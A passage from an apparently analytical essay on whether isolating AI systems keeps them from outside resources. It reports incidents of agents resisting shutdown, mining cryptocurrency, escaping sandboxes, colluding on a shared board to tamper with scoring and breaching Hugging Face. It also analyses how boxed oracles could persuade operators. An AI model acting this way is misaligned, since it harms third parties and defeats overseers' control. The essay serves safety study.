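Later studies have tried newer models and different situations. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, partly because models may have seen existing tests in their training data. It covers seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in the earlier experiments, agents' stated reasons for not complying with shutdown include prioritizing the task.

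Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions. Their prompts didn't stress finishing a task. In separate research, a Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once prompts stopped stressing this. It also isn't obvious how keeping the other model running would have helped Gemini with anything, so an unfinished task is a less convincing explanation here.

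### Enclosures that turned out to be open

According to P3, an isolated system cannot obtain outside resources. This is true by definition if "isolated" means that the system can reach nothing outside, but then nobody can tell from a machine's design alone whether it is isolated. If "isolated" means that operators have put the system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain whatever runs in it, then P3 is a factual claim and may be false.

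ROME, an agent that Alibaba researchers trained to write and run software, used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes how the researchers found out. Early one morning, firewall alerts showed traffic from the training servers that resembled cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to get into the internal network. The researchers suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

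Mining turns computing power into money, so this closely resembles Omohundro's resource drive, but the tasks neither asked for mining nor required it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and it doesn't identify a goal that the money would have served. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent in training can divert resources, but much weaker evidence that it did so as a means to its task. If mining didn't help with any goal, the case is also a problem for P1, because the agent then had a habit of gathering resources it had no use for.

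The processors were already inside the enclosure, but the agent needed an outside network on which mined currency is worth something. If the enclosure had had no outgoing connection, the agent could still have wasted the processors' time, but it could not have earned money with it.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models reached the internet and got into the systems of three real organizations. The models didn't have to break out, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds a fourth incident, which had the same cause and went unnoticed from January until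 August.

Each model's task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the models crossed the boundary because they were still looking for the secret. The clearest case in these disclosures of a model seeking a resource as a means to its task came in one run, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to get an account on a public software site. It needed an email address for the account, a phone number for the email address, and money for the phone number. It tried several ways of getting money, failed, and then found a free email provider. Nothing in the task mentioned money, and the model sought it only because it was useful for the next step.

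The operators had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This was false, and it probably made things worse, because a system has less reason to hold back if it believes everything it can reach is part of an exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

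The OpenAI incident is a more direct challenge to P3, because the agents got through an enclosure that the company had tested and believed to be sound. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a security test under reduced safeguards when they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal team had noticed some unauthorized internet access during training in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't learn of its significance.

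The operators had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in the week from July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By pooling their work and computing power, they could do far more than any one agent could alone. Other isolated agents can therefore be an outside resource for an isolated agent. Checking each sandbox separately doesn't rule this out if the sandboxes share any service.

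The agents crossed boundaries mainly to pass the test, and acquiring resources was one part of that effort. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted login credentials or infrastructure that the group could share.

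OpenAI also describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is closer to the general drive Omohundro predicted, in which a system gathers things useful for many purposes before it has a particular use for them. Other agents recognized what was happening as unethical and refused to take part.

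The agents also gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks by cheating, but they had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, but the mistaken belief was enough to keep them going for days. Making outside resources useless to an isolated system may therefore not stop it from seeking them if it still thinks they are useful.

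Other reported escapes make this hard to dismiss as a single accident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had disclosed another case a day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub. Two weeks later, Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reported further escapes, including one in which an agent broke into a real website.

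These were software sandboxes with some connection to other machines, so they don't show that a computer with no network hardware would fail in the same way. Such a computer is also less useful, because its operators have to supply everything the system needs in advance or carry it in by hand. OpenAI's agents had access to the service they exploited because they needed it to install software for their work.

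In response, OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes. It is also addressing the agents' reasons for leaving them by expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken or impossible task and stopping. The wording of the agents' instructions and the software around the agents also seem to affect their behavior a great deal. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

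## How operators become a route to outside resources

A computer with no network hardware would have kept the agents in these incidents off the internet, but somebody would still have read what they wrote. Suppose a drug company runs a system on such a computer and asks it to propose new molecules. A chemist reads the formula it prints and orders a synthesis, and the laboratory spends money, materials and several months finding out whether the compound works. The company then types the result into the computer as the system's score.

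The enclosure has no flaws in this story, yet the system has influenced how the company spends resources that it could never have touched itself. This is the central objection to P3, the premise that an isolated system can obtain no outside resources. It relies on a chain of four steps:

1. The system produces an output.
2. An operator reads the output and acts on it.
3. The act changes something in the outside world.
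4. The change affects the system's score, or something else the system cares about.

If any step is missing, the system can't serve its goal through the operator. But people run a system to use its output, so they read it, act on it and get some result. The only step they can often do without is the one where that result counts toward the system's goal, and whether it does depends on how they score and train the system, not on how they confine it.

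GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* points out that an oracle isn't causally isolated, because it has a channel for questions and another for answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a perfect box, and the remaining problem is that "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

### Diagrams of what a system can influence

A causal influence diagram shows such chains by drawing a decision problem as nodes and arrows. It has a node for the system's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for things in its surroundings. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. An arrow from A to the decision means that the system knows A when it decides. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses these diagrams to study whether people can get an AI system to report what it knows.

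In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use the diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, their formal counterpart to the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts to show a reader and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the clicks both directly and through their effect on the reader's opinions.

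To find out whether the system has an incentive to influence the opinions, start with its best choice of posts and work out the expected clicks. Then keep those posts, but replace the reader's opinions with the ones that some other choice of posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the opinions are a means of getting clicks. Written out for any variable X and alternative decision d, the condition is

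E[U when X takes the value that d would give it] ≠ E[U]

where U is the system's utility and the condition has to hold for every optimal policy. In the example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional readers may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

Checking this condition requires numbers, but Everitt and colleagues also prove a test that requires only the diagram. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if the arrows lead from the system's decision to X and from X to the system's utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so replacing the value of X makes no difference. They also show how to choose numbers for any diagram with such a path so that the incentive exists. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same path is necessary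 for an agent to bring about an outcome intentionally.

The incentive therefore can't exist without a path, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The theorem covers a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the test also applies to systems that act many times.

In these terms, isolation removes the arrows from the system's decision to outside resources but leaves those from the resources to the system's utility. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has "value of control" if the system would do better by setting it, whether or not it can. For the sealed agent in the Bit Universe, outside energy still has value of control, worth 2 points, although the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

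An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used "incentive" to mean value of control. By that definition, a perfectly isolated system still has an incentive to control outside resources. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an isolated system and still disagree about whether isolation has removed its incentive. If an incentive exists only where some available action would raise the system's score, perfect isolation removes it, and the remaining question is whether operators reconnect the system's actions to outside resources.

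### Four isolated systems

Four hypothetical systems run on identical computers with no network connection and can only print text, but their goals differ.

| The system's goal | Path from its answer to its goal | Is the operator on the path? | Are outside resources on the path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases of malaria worldwide | answer → operator's action → outside world → goal | Yes | Yes |
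| A high mark from the operator | answer → operator's opinion → score | Yes | Only if the operator can supply some before marking |
| A high total over many questions | answer → operator's later decisions → later scores | Yes | Yes, such as new hardware |
| A pass from a program that checks one proof, after which the system is switched off | answer → checking program → score | No | No |

The malaria system has the most obvious route to outside resources. It can't distribute mosquito nets, but a health ministry that reads its advice can, so the system has an incentive to influence the ministry's budget.

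The system whose goal is a high mark may have no use for anything outside the room, since the operator marks the answer before acting on it. But it does have an incentive to influence the operator's opinion, because a convincing answer may get as high a mark as a correct one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar path for debate, a proposal in which two systems argue in front of a person and the more convincing one gets the reward. Debate exists because operators sometimes need to reward a system long before anyone can check its answer, as when they ask how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years.

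If a system's score adds up over many questions, the operator affects later scores even when a machine marks every answer, by deciding what to ask next, whether to buy more memory and when to retire the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that such a system could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Only the proof-writing system has no path through the operator. People may read its proof later, and the proof may change what they do, but nothing that happens after the switch-off affects the score. The system still has an incentive to influence the checking program, either by writing a correct proof or by finding a bug that makes the program accept a bad one. A finished proof can also have large effects on the world, for example if it helps someone break a code. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave such side effects out of their definition, which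 covers only what a system has reason to bring about, not everything its decision will cause.

The system's goal also has to be the one in the table. If training has left the proof-writing system with a goal about the outside world, it is in the same position as the malaria system, however its operators score it. The diagram's arrows have to be correct too. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues write that a diagram should contain a path from X to Y whenever changing X from outside could affect Y. If staff read the proofs as they come out and can overrule the checking program, the operator is on the path.

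The same paper gives a reason for optimism. Developers often train question-answering systems on a fixed set of questions with known answers, and nothing the system prints during training can change which answer is right. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues expect such a system to keep acting as if this were true once people use it, even if its answers then affect events. But developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so even during training, a chatbot's answers affect its score through a person's opinion.

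*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it takes the diagram as given and derives the agent's incentives from it. The paper adds that an incentive affects behavior only if it enters the agent's own decision problem. A system that doesn't know that operators buy hardware won't write its answers with hardware in mind.

### A worst-case oracle

Because Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't know how capable future systems would be, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions operators would take, they assumed the worst about all three. Their model begins just after a person has asked the oracle a question. The oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, which they call *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release. Only release brings the maximum possible reward.

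An oracle that maximizes reward will choose *e*. This follows from the assumptions, so the model isn't evidence that any real oracle has such an output available. The model is meant to set a standard for designs. If an oracle has no reason to choose *e* even here, it should be safe in easier cases too.

Assuming that *e* exists may be pessimistic, but nobody could rule it out. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^2,863 different texts of 2,000 characters, and at least one of them might persuade an operator. The oracle would still have to find such a text, which may also be hard, and if it can't, the text's existence doesn't give it any more options in practice.

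The assumption that every other outcome brings strictly less reward is just as important. If a correct answer already earned the maximum reward and the oracle were certain of its answer, release would not increase its reward. But a real oracle is rarely certain, and one that is 95% sure of an answer might become 99% sure with more computing power. Even the modest goal of answering correctly therefore gives it some use for resources. GreaterWrong's entry gives an extreme example, an oracle that would answer a question better if it turned all matter outside the box into computers.

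### What operators can provide

Operators are most likely to guard against releasing the system, but release is only one of the things they can give it.

| What an operator might do | How it could help the system's goal |
|---|---|
| Release the system or connect it to a network | It could act on the outside world directly |
| Give it more hardware or running time | Its answers would improve |
| Ask it easier questions | Its score would rise without better answers |
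| Keep it running | It would have more chances to score |
| Copy it | More copies could work on the goal, and losing one would matter less |
| Act on its advice | The outside world would change in ways its goal favors |

Apart from release, these are ordinary management decisions. Companies buy more hardware for systems that do well and shut down the ones that don't. A system can therefore gain resources through its operators simply by giving useful answers, without lying or asking for anything. The operators want much of this influence, and calling it an escape would be odd.

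A problem arises when the answers that bring in resources differ from those that would serve the operators best. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) gives two examples. An oracle might design brilliant technology with harmful features that nobody can detect. Or it might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to switch it off, whatever it did. Neither requires an operator to decide that the system should go free, so choosing incorruptible operators would not prevent them.

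Armstrong also discusses how an advanced system could persuade people directly, by playing on their rivalries, weaknesses in their institutions and moral dilemmas. Good intentions don't protect against this, because the system can offer to end poverty or disease, and a kind person has more reason than a selfish one to accept. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyzes many ways of controlling an oracle and also discusses psychological weaknesses that the oracle could exploit.

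People are a weak point partly because the other precautions are stronger. Builders know how to surround a computer with metal shielding and concrete, and Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones. An oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock through a blinking light, but it can't break through a wall without limbs. If the physical enclosure is good, the remaining way out is social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something. For this reason, both papers describe oracles as safer than unconfined systems of the same ability, but not safe.

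These claims about persuasion concern systems far more capable than any human, and Armstrong supports them mostly by asking readers to imagine being such a system. He argues that because most people can think of a few plausible methods, the system would think of better ones. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some attempts to work, but estimating how likely a particular operator is to agree to a particular request requires evidence about how people respond to AI systems.

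### Systems that nobody questions

Operators might try to avoid this by never asking the system anything. The simulated worlds Chalmers proposed are a version of this idea, since people could watch the systems inside without talking to them.

Operators who build an isolated world for an AI system want to learn from it, so they have to observe it, and what they see can affect what they do next. This makes the system's behavior a form of output. If the operators see the system solve a hard engineering problem, they may copy the solution or decide that such a capable system deserves access to real laboratories.

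Operators can affect whether a system achieves its goal even if that goal lies entirely inside the simulation. They control the computer that runs the simulated world, so they can pause that world, speed it up or give it more memory. The system's behavior can influence these decisions, which in turn can change the simulated world and the system's progress toward its goal.

To use this route, the system needs some idea that it is being watched and what might impress its watchers. If it has had access to human writing, it already has a lot of information about people. Otherwise, it has to rely on clues in the design of its environment.

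Restricting what the system learns should still help with weaker systems. Armstrong expects it to help less than restricting outputs, because a superintelligence could deduce a lot from any question, and its operators can't calculate how much they have revealed. A system that receives no questions at least avoids that leak. It may also have little reason to perform for an audience it thinks probably isn't there, especially if performing takes time away from its goal.

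### When a request is worth making

The Bit Universe can show how likely an operator must be to agree for a request to be worth making. In the earlier example, the agent's region had four 1s and four 0s, and its best score was 6 on its own energy and 8 with enough energy from outside. Now suppose the region is sealed off from the outside, but an operator reads the agent's messages and, with probability p, supplies all the energy the agent needs.

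The agent's score is the same whether the energy comes from a flaw in the enclosure or from a helpful person, so the calculation is the same as for a gap in the wall that opens with probability p. If sending a message uses no energy, the expected score is 6 + 2p, compared with 6 for not asking, so asking raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. If the message uses one unit of energy, the expected score is 5 + 2p, and asking raises it only if p is more than one half.

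The result also depends on how much the agent can gain. In a second region ten times as large, with forty 1s and forty 0s, the agent's best score is 60 without help and 80 with it. The table shows when a request is worth making in each region.

| What the request costs | Region with four 0s | Region with forty 0s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p above 0 | p above 0 |
| One unit of energy | p above 50% | p above 5% |
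| Two units of energy | Never | p above about 5.3% |
| Nothing, but the operator ends the run after refusing | p above 50% | p above 50% |

A fixed loss for asking the operator is a good safeguard when the agent has little to gain. In the small region, giving up two units to ask leaves the agent with at most 6 points, which it could have had without asking. In the large region, giving up the same two units leaves it with 78 points if the operator agrees and 59 if not. It would have 60 without asking, so it breaks even if the operator has a one in nineteen chance of agreeing.

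Switching the agent off after a refused request works differently, because the agent loses all the points it had yet to earn. In the large region, an agent that asks at the start ends with either 80 points or 40, so asking is worthwhile only if p is above one half, as in the small region. Armstrong makes the same point informally, writing that the risk of getting caught would push an oracle toward friendlier behavior. But operators can punish only requests they recognize, and a good answer that leads them to buy more hardware doesn't look like a request.

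All eight entries in the table have the same causal influence diagram, with a path from the message through the operator and the energy to the score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't compare the strength of incentives. The diagram shows that the operator is a possible route to resources, but whether that route is worth taking depends on the numbers.

Restricting an AI's outputs makes it slower to reach outside resources through its operators. Armstrong considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and expects manipulation to take it considerably longer. Three such answers have 27 possible combinations, enough to encode one letter or a space, so a 500-character message would take 1,500 answers, and someone would have to decode them. In the model, this means that each message takes a lot of effort and p is low.

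Restricting an AI to narrow outputs does less to limit its influence through the content of its answers, as Armstrong also notes. A single bit can be valuable if someone acts on it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a game in which a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places and two players each search one. If exactly one player picks the right place, that player gets everything; otherwise, they split it equally. Without advice, each expects half. If an AI tells only one player where to look, that player expects three-quarters, so the one-bit answer shifts a quarter of the treasure's expected value from one player to the other.

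Careful operators mainly lower p. They can refuse unusual requests, or ask several different oracles the same question and distrust answers that disagree. Armstrong suggests thoroughly checking a random sample of an oracle's answers, chosen only after it has given them, so that it can't predict which ones will be checked. He estimates that checking a thousand answers would give a good idea of how trustworthy the system is.

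Even if p is low, an agent can succeed by asking many times. If an operator has a 1% chance of agreeing to each request, and the requests are independent, the operator will agree to at least one of a hundred requests about 63% of the time. A real operator would probably become suspicious well before the hundredth. Small gifts can also add up. In the small region, the agent gains nothing from one unit of outside energy but does gain from two, so limiting each gift to one unit won't stop an agent that gets two gifts.

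None of these precautions changes what outside energy is worth to the agent. The difference between 6 points and 8 is the same whether the operator is careless or strict. If a new operator is easier to persuade, or the agent finds an easier way to ask, a request that was not worth making can become worthwhile without any change in the agent.

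## How often people are persuaded by AI systems or give them resources

A request to an operator is worth making only if p, the chance that the operator agrees, is high enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. Nobody has measured p for people who guard a capable isolated system. The existing evidence comes from role-playing games, experiments on members of the public, and a few cases in which people gave a real system money or campaigned to keep it running.

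### The AI-box games

In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, says people kept asking him why nobody could keep an AI harmless by isolating it in its computer. When he answered that a superintelligence would persuade someone to let it out, they said it could never persuade them. To settle the matter, he invented a game in which he played the AI himself, and he began playing it in 2002.

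The two players exchange typed messages, usually for two hours. The other player, called the gatekeeper, has a financial stake in refusing to release the AI. According to the rules summarized in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words isn't enough. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up.

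Yudkowsky played five games and reportedly won three. *AI-box experiment*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists two wins in 2002, then one win and two losses in a later round, which players remember as having much higher stakes. Other people's results are also mixed. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes winning one game as the AI and then losing two to the players who had bid the most for a chance to play.

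Yudkowsky's five games, in which three gatekeepers released the AI, are weak evidence of how often people give in. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. They were volunteers, and most had an interest in the argument the game was meant to settle. Yudkowsky has kept the transcripts private, so nobody can check whether what worked in the game would work on someone guarding a real system. A real operator, unlike the gatekeepers, could also walk away from the screen. Finally, a human played the AI. A human might argue less well than a superintelligence, but might also find it easier to persuade someone who knew that nothing would actually escape.

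Still, if the players reported the results honestly, the games refute the claim that prompted them. Several people agreed even though they knew exactly what the other player wanted and would lose money by agreeing. An operator's firm decision to refuse therefore doesn't guarantee that p is zero.

### Experiments on opinions

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems, though researchers ask participants to do much less than release an AI system from isolation. They typically ask participants how much they agree with a statement, have them chat with a system that argues for one side, and then ask again.

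In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher (plausible range 26% to 161%) than when the opponent was a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, which could be due to chance.

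Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that the personal facts had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion, because the difference between GPT-4 with and without those facts was no longer statistically significant. Even with the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans on the topics people felt most strongly about. The groups were too small to show whether an operator with firm views is harder to persuade, though this result might suggest it.

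*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference overall between AI and human persuaders. Results varied a lot between studies, several of which used models as old as GPT-3.

In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive setup they could have assembled would have moved people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. In a follow-up a month later,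 people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Operators have some reason not to judge a system's persuasiveness by its size. In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a system with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, and the more persuasive one made more inaccurate claims. A developer could therefore make a system more persuasive and less reliable with an update that operators might regard as minor.

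### Experiments against expert persuaders

Newer models are more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The best human performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points, on average, each group moved people's opinions on British policy questions, and how much further AI moved them.

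| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

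The researchers also tested a restriction that operators of an isolated system could copy. To match the debaters, they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. With these limits, the AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters. This supports Armstrong's view that a narrower output channel makes manipulation harder, but the restricted AI still moved people nearly 10 points, as much as the best humans did.

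When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers little reassurance if an operator can do something irreversible on the day of the conversation, such as plugging in a network cable, but it offers more for decisions that take months, such as a large hardware purchase. It is also a reason to make operators wait before they act on an unusual request.

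### Experiments on actions

A system can gain resources only if an operator acts, and people don't always act on a changed opinion. In the last of these experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

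In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

This figure is probably the closest of these to p, but an operator's situation differs in important ways. Signing a petition takes almost no effort. The effect was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Their counterpart in a laboratory would be an engineer who already thinks the system should have more computing power, not a guard with orders to refuse it.

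Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A developer who tests only whether a system changes people's opinions may therefore learn little about whether it could get an operator to act.

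### People who expect persuasion

Most of these participants had no reason to resist. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Operators would know they were talking to an AI, and their employers could warn and train them.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before discussing politics with a chatbot, some participants read a short notice that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Their opinions changed 48% less than those of people who had read nothing (plausible range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, they also told some participants which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no clear difference.

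Training people gave a similar result in the experiment *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). Some participants first did an exercise in which they played a language model in training. Their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI were 42% lower than other participants' across three scenarios, including a request for a donation.

Warnings have done less in other settings. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalog, in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. The results depended on how people shopped and what they knew:

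| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| A chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and visible labels | 55.5% |
| The same, without a warning, and with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The difference between the second and third rows is small enough that it could be due to chance. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so even if the difference is real, the warning removed only about 14% of the chatbot's influence. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less effective but also harder to detect. Only 15% of people in that group reported noticing any bias, and operators can't report attempts to influence them that they don't notice.

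*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is about a chatbot that took people's side in their personal problems. Labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but didn't make it less influential. Perhaps a warning helps mainly when people have a reason to resist. Someone with political convictions may want to defend them, but a shopper loses little by buying a sponsored book, and a person with a personal problem may welcome support.

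Operators also see how a system's earlier advice turned out. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants answered quiz questions for money while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was more persuasive than paid humans in both cases, and it affected participants' earnings. But people followed its advice less in later rounds, after seeing that it was unreliable. Good records of a system's mistakes should therefore protect its operators, though not from a system that gives excellent advice for a year and bad advice once.

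None of these experiments imposed a serious penalty for giving in or required a second person to approve the decision, and many workplaces do both. For a trained operator with clear orders, p is probably far below the 20% or so in the petition experiment. But the evidence doesn't show whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million, and a system that loses nothing by asking has some incentive to ask either way.

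### Models trained on users' approval

In the examples so far, people had told the models to be persuasive. Training can produce the same behavior without such instructions if the reward comes from a person's opinion.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users played by other models. Before this, the model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all the situations they tested. After a few rounds of the new training, it told users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraged plans that would harm them, because the simulated users rewarded these responses.

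In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward such behavior. The model learned to recognize them from background details and treated everyone else normally. This matters for any estimate of p, because the average operator may be very unlikely to agree while a few are likely to. A laboratory that tests a system only on its most careful staff may therefore miss the problem.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, though it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left a subtler kind of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

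The users were simulated, and the model gained only higher ratings, not money or hardware. In the closest real case, which was milder, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had not intended the flattery and noticed the problem only after releasing the update.

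### People who helped a system

In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe that the model was sentient and said so publicly. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treats this as a case of inadvertent persuasion. LaMDA gained no resources from the episode, and there is no evidence that it was trying to. But Lemoine was one of its operators, and Google dismissed him after he acted on its answers.

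People sent money to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. In the summer of 2024, the American investor Marc Andreessen exchanged messages with it and then sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin. That autumn, an anonymous person launched a cryptocurrency inspired by the chatbot's posts. The chatbot promoted it, and speculators drove its total value to hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of them sent coins to the chatbot's digital wallet.

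The chatbot only wrote posts, including some about wanting money and better hardware. Ayrey chose the text he trained it on, ran its account and managed its money. Andreessen knew he was dealing with a chatbot and seems to have found the experiment interesting, while the speculators hoped to get rich. The case is good evidence that an AI system can receive a large sum without any means of taking it. It is poor evidence that one can persuade people to give it money against their interests, and it doesn't show that the chatbot had a goal that the money would serve.

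Users have also tried to protect a system from being switched off. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users launched petitions and campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI went ahead. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

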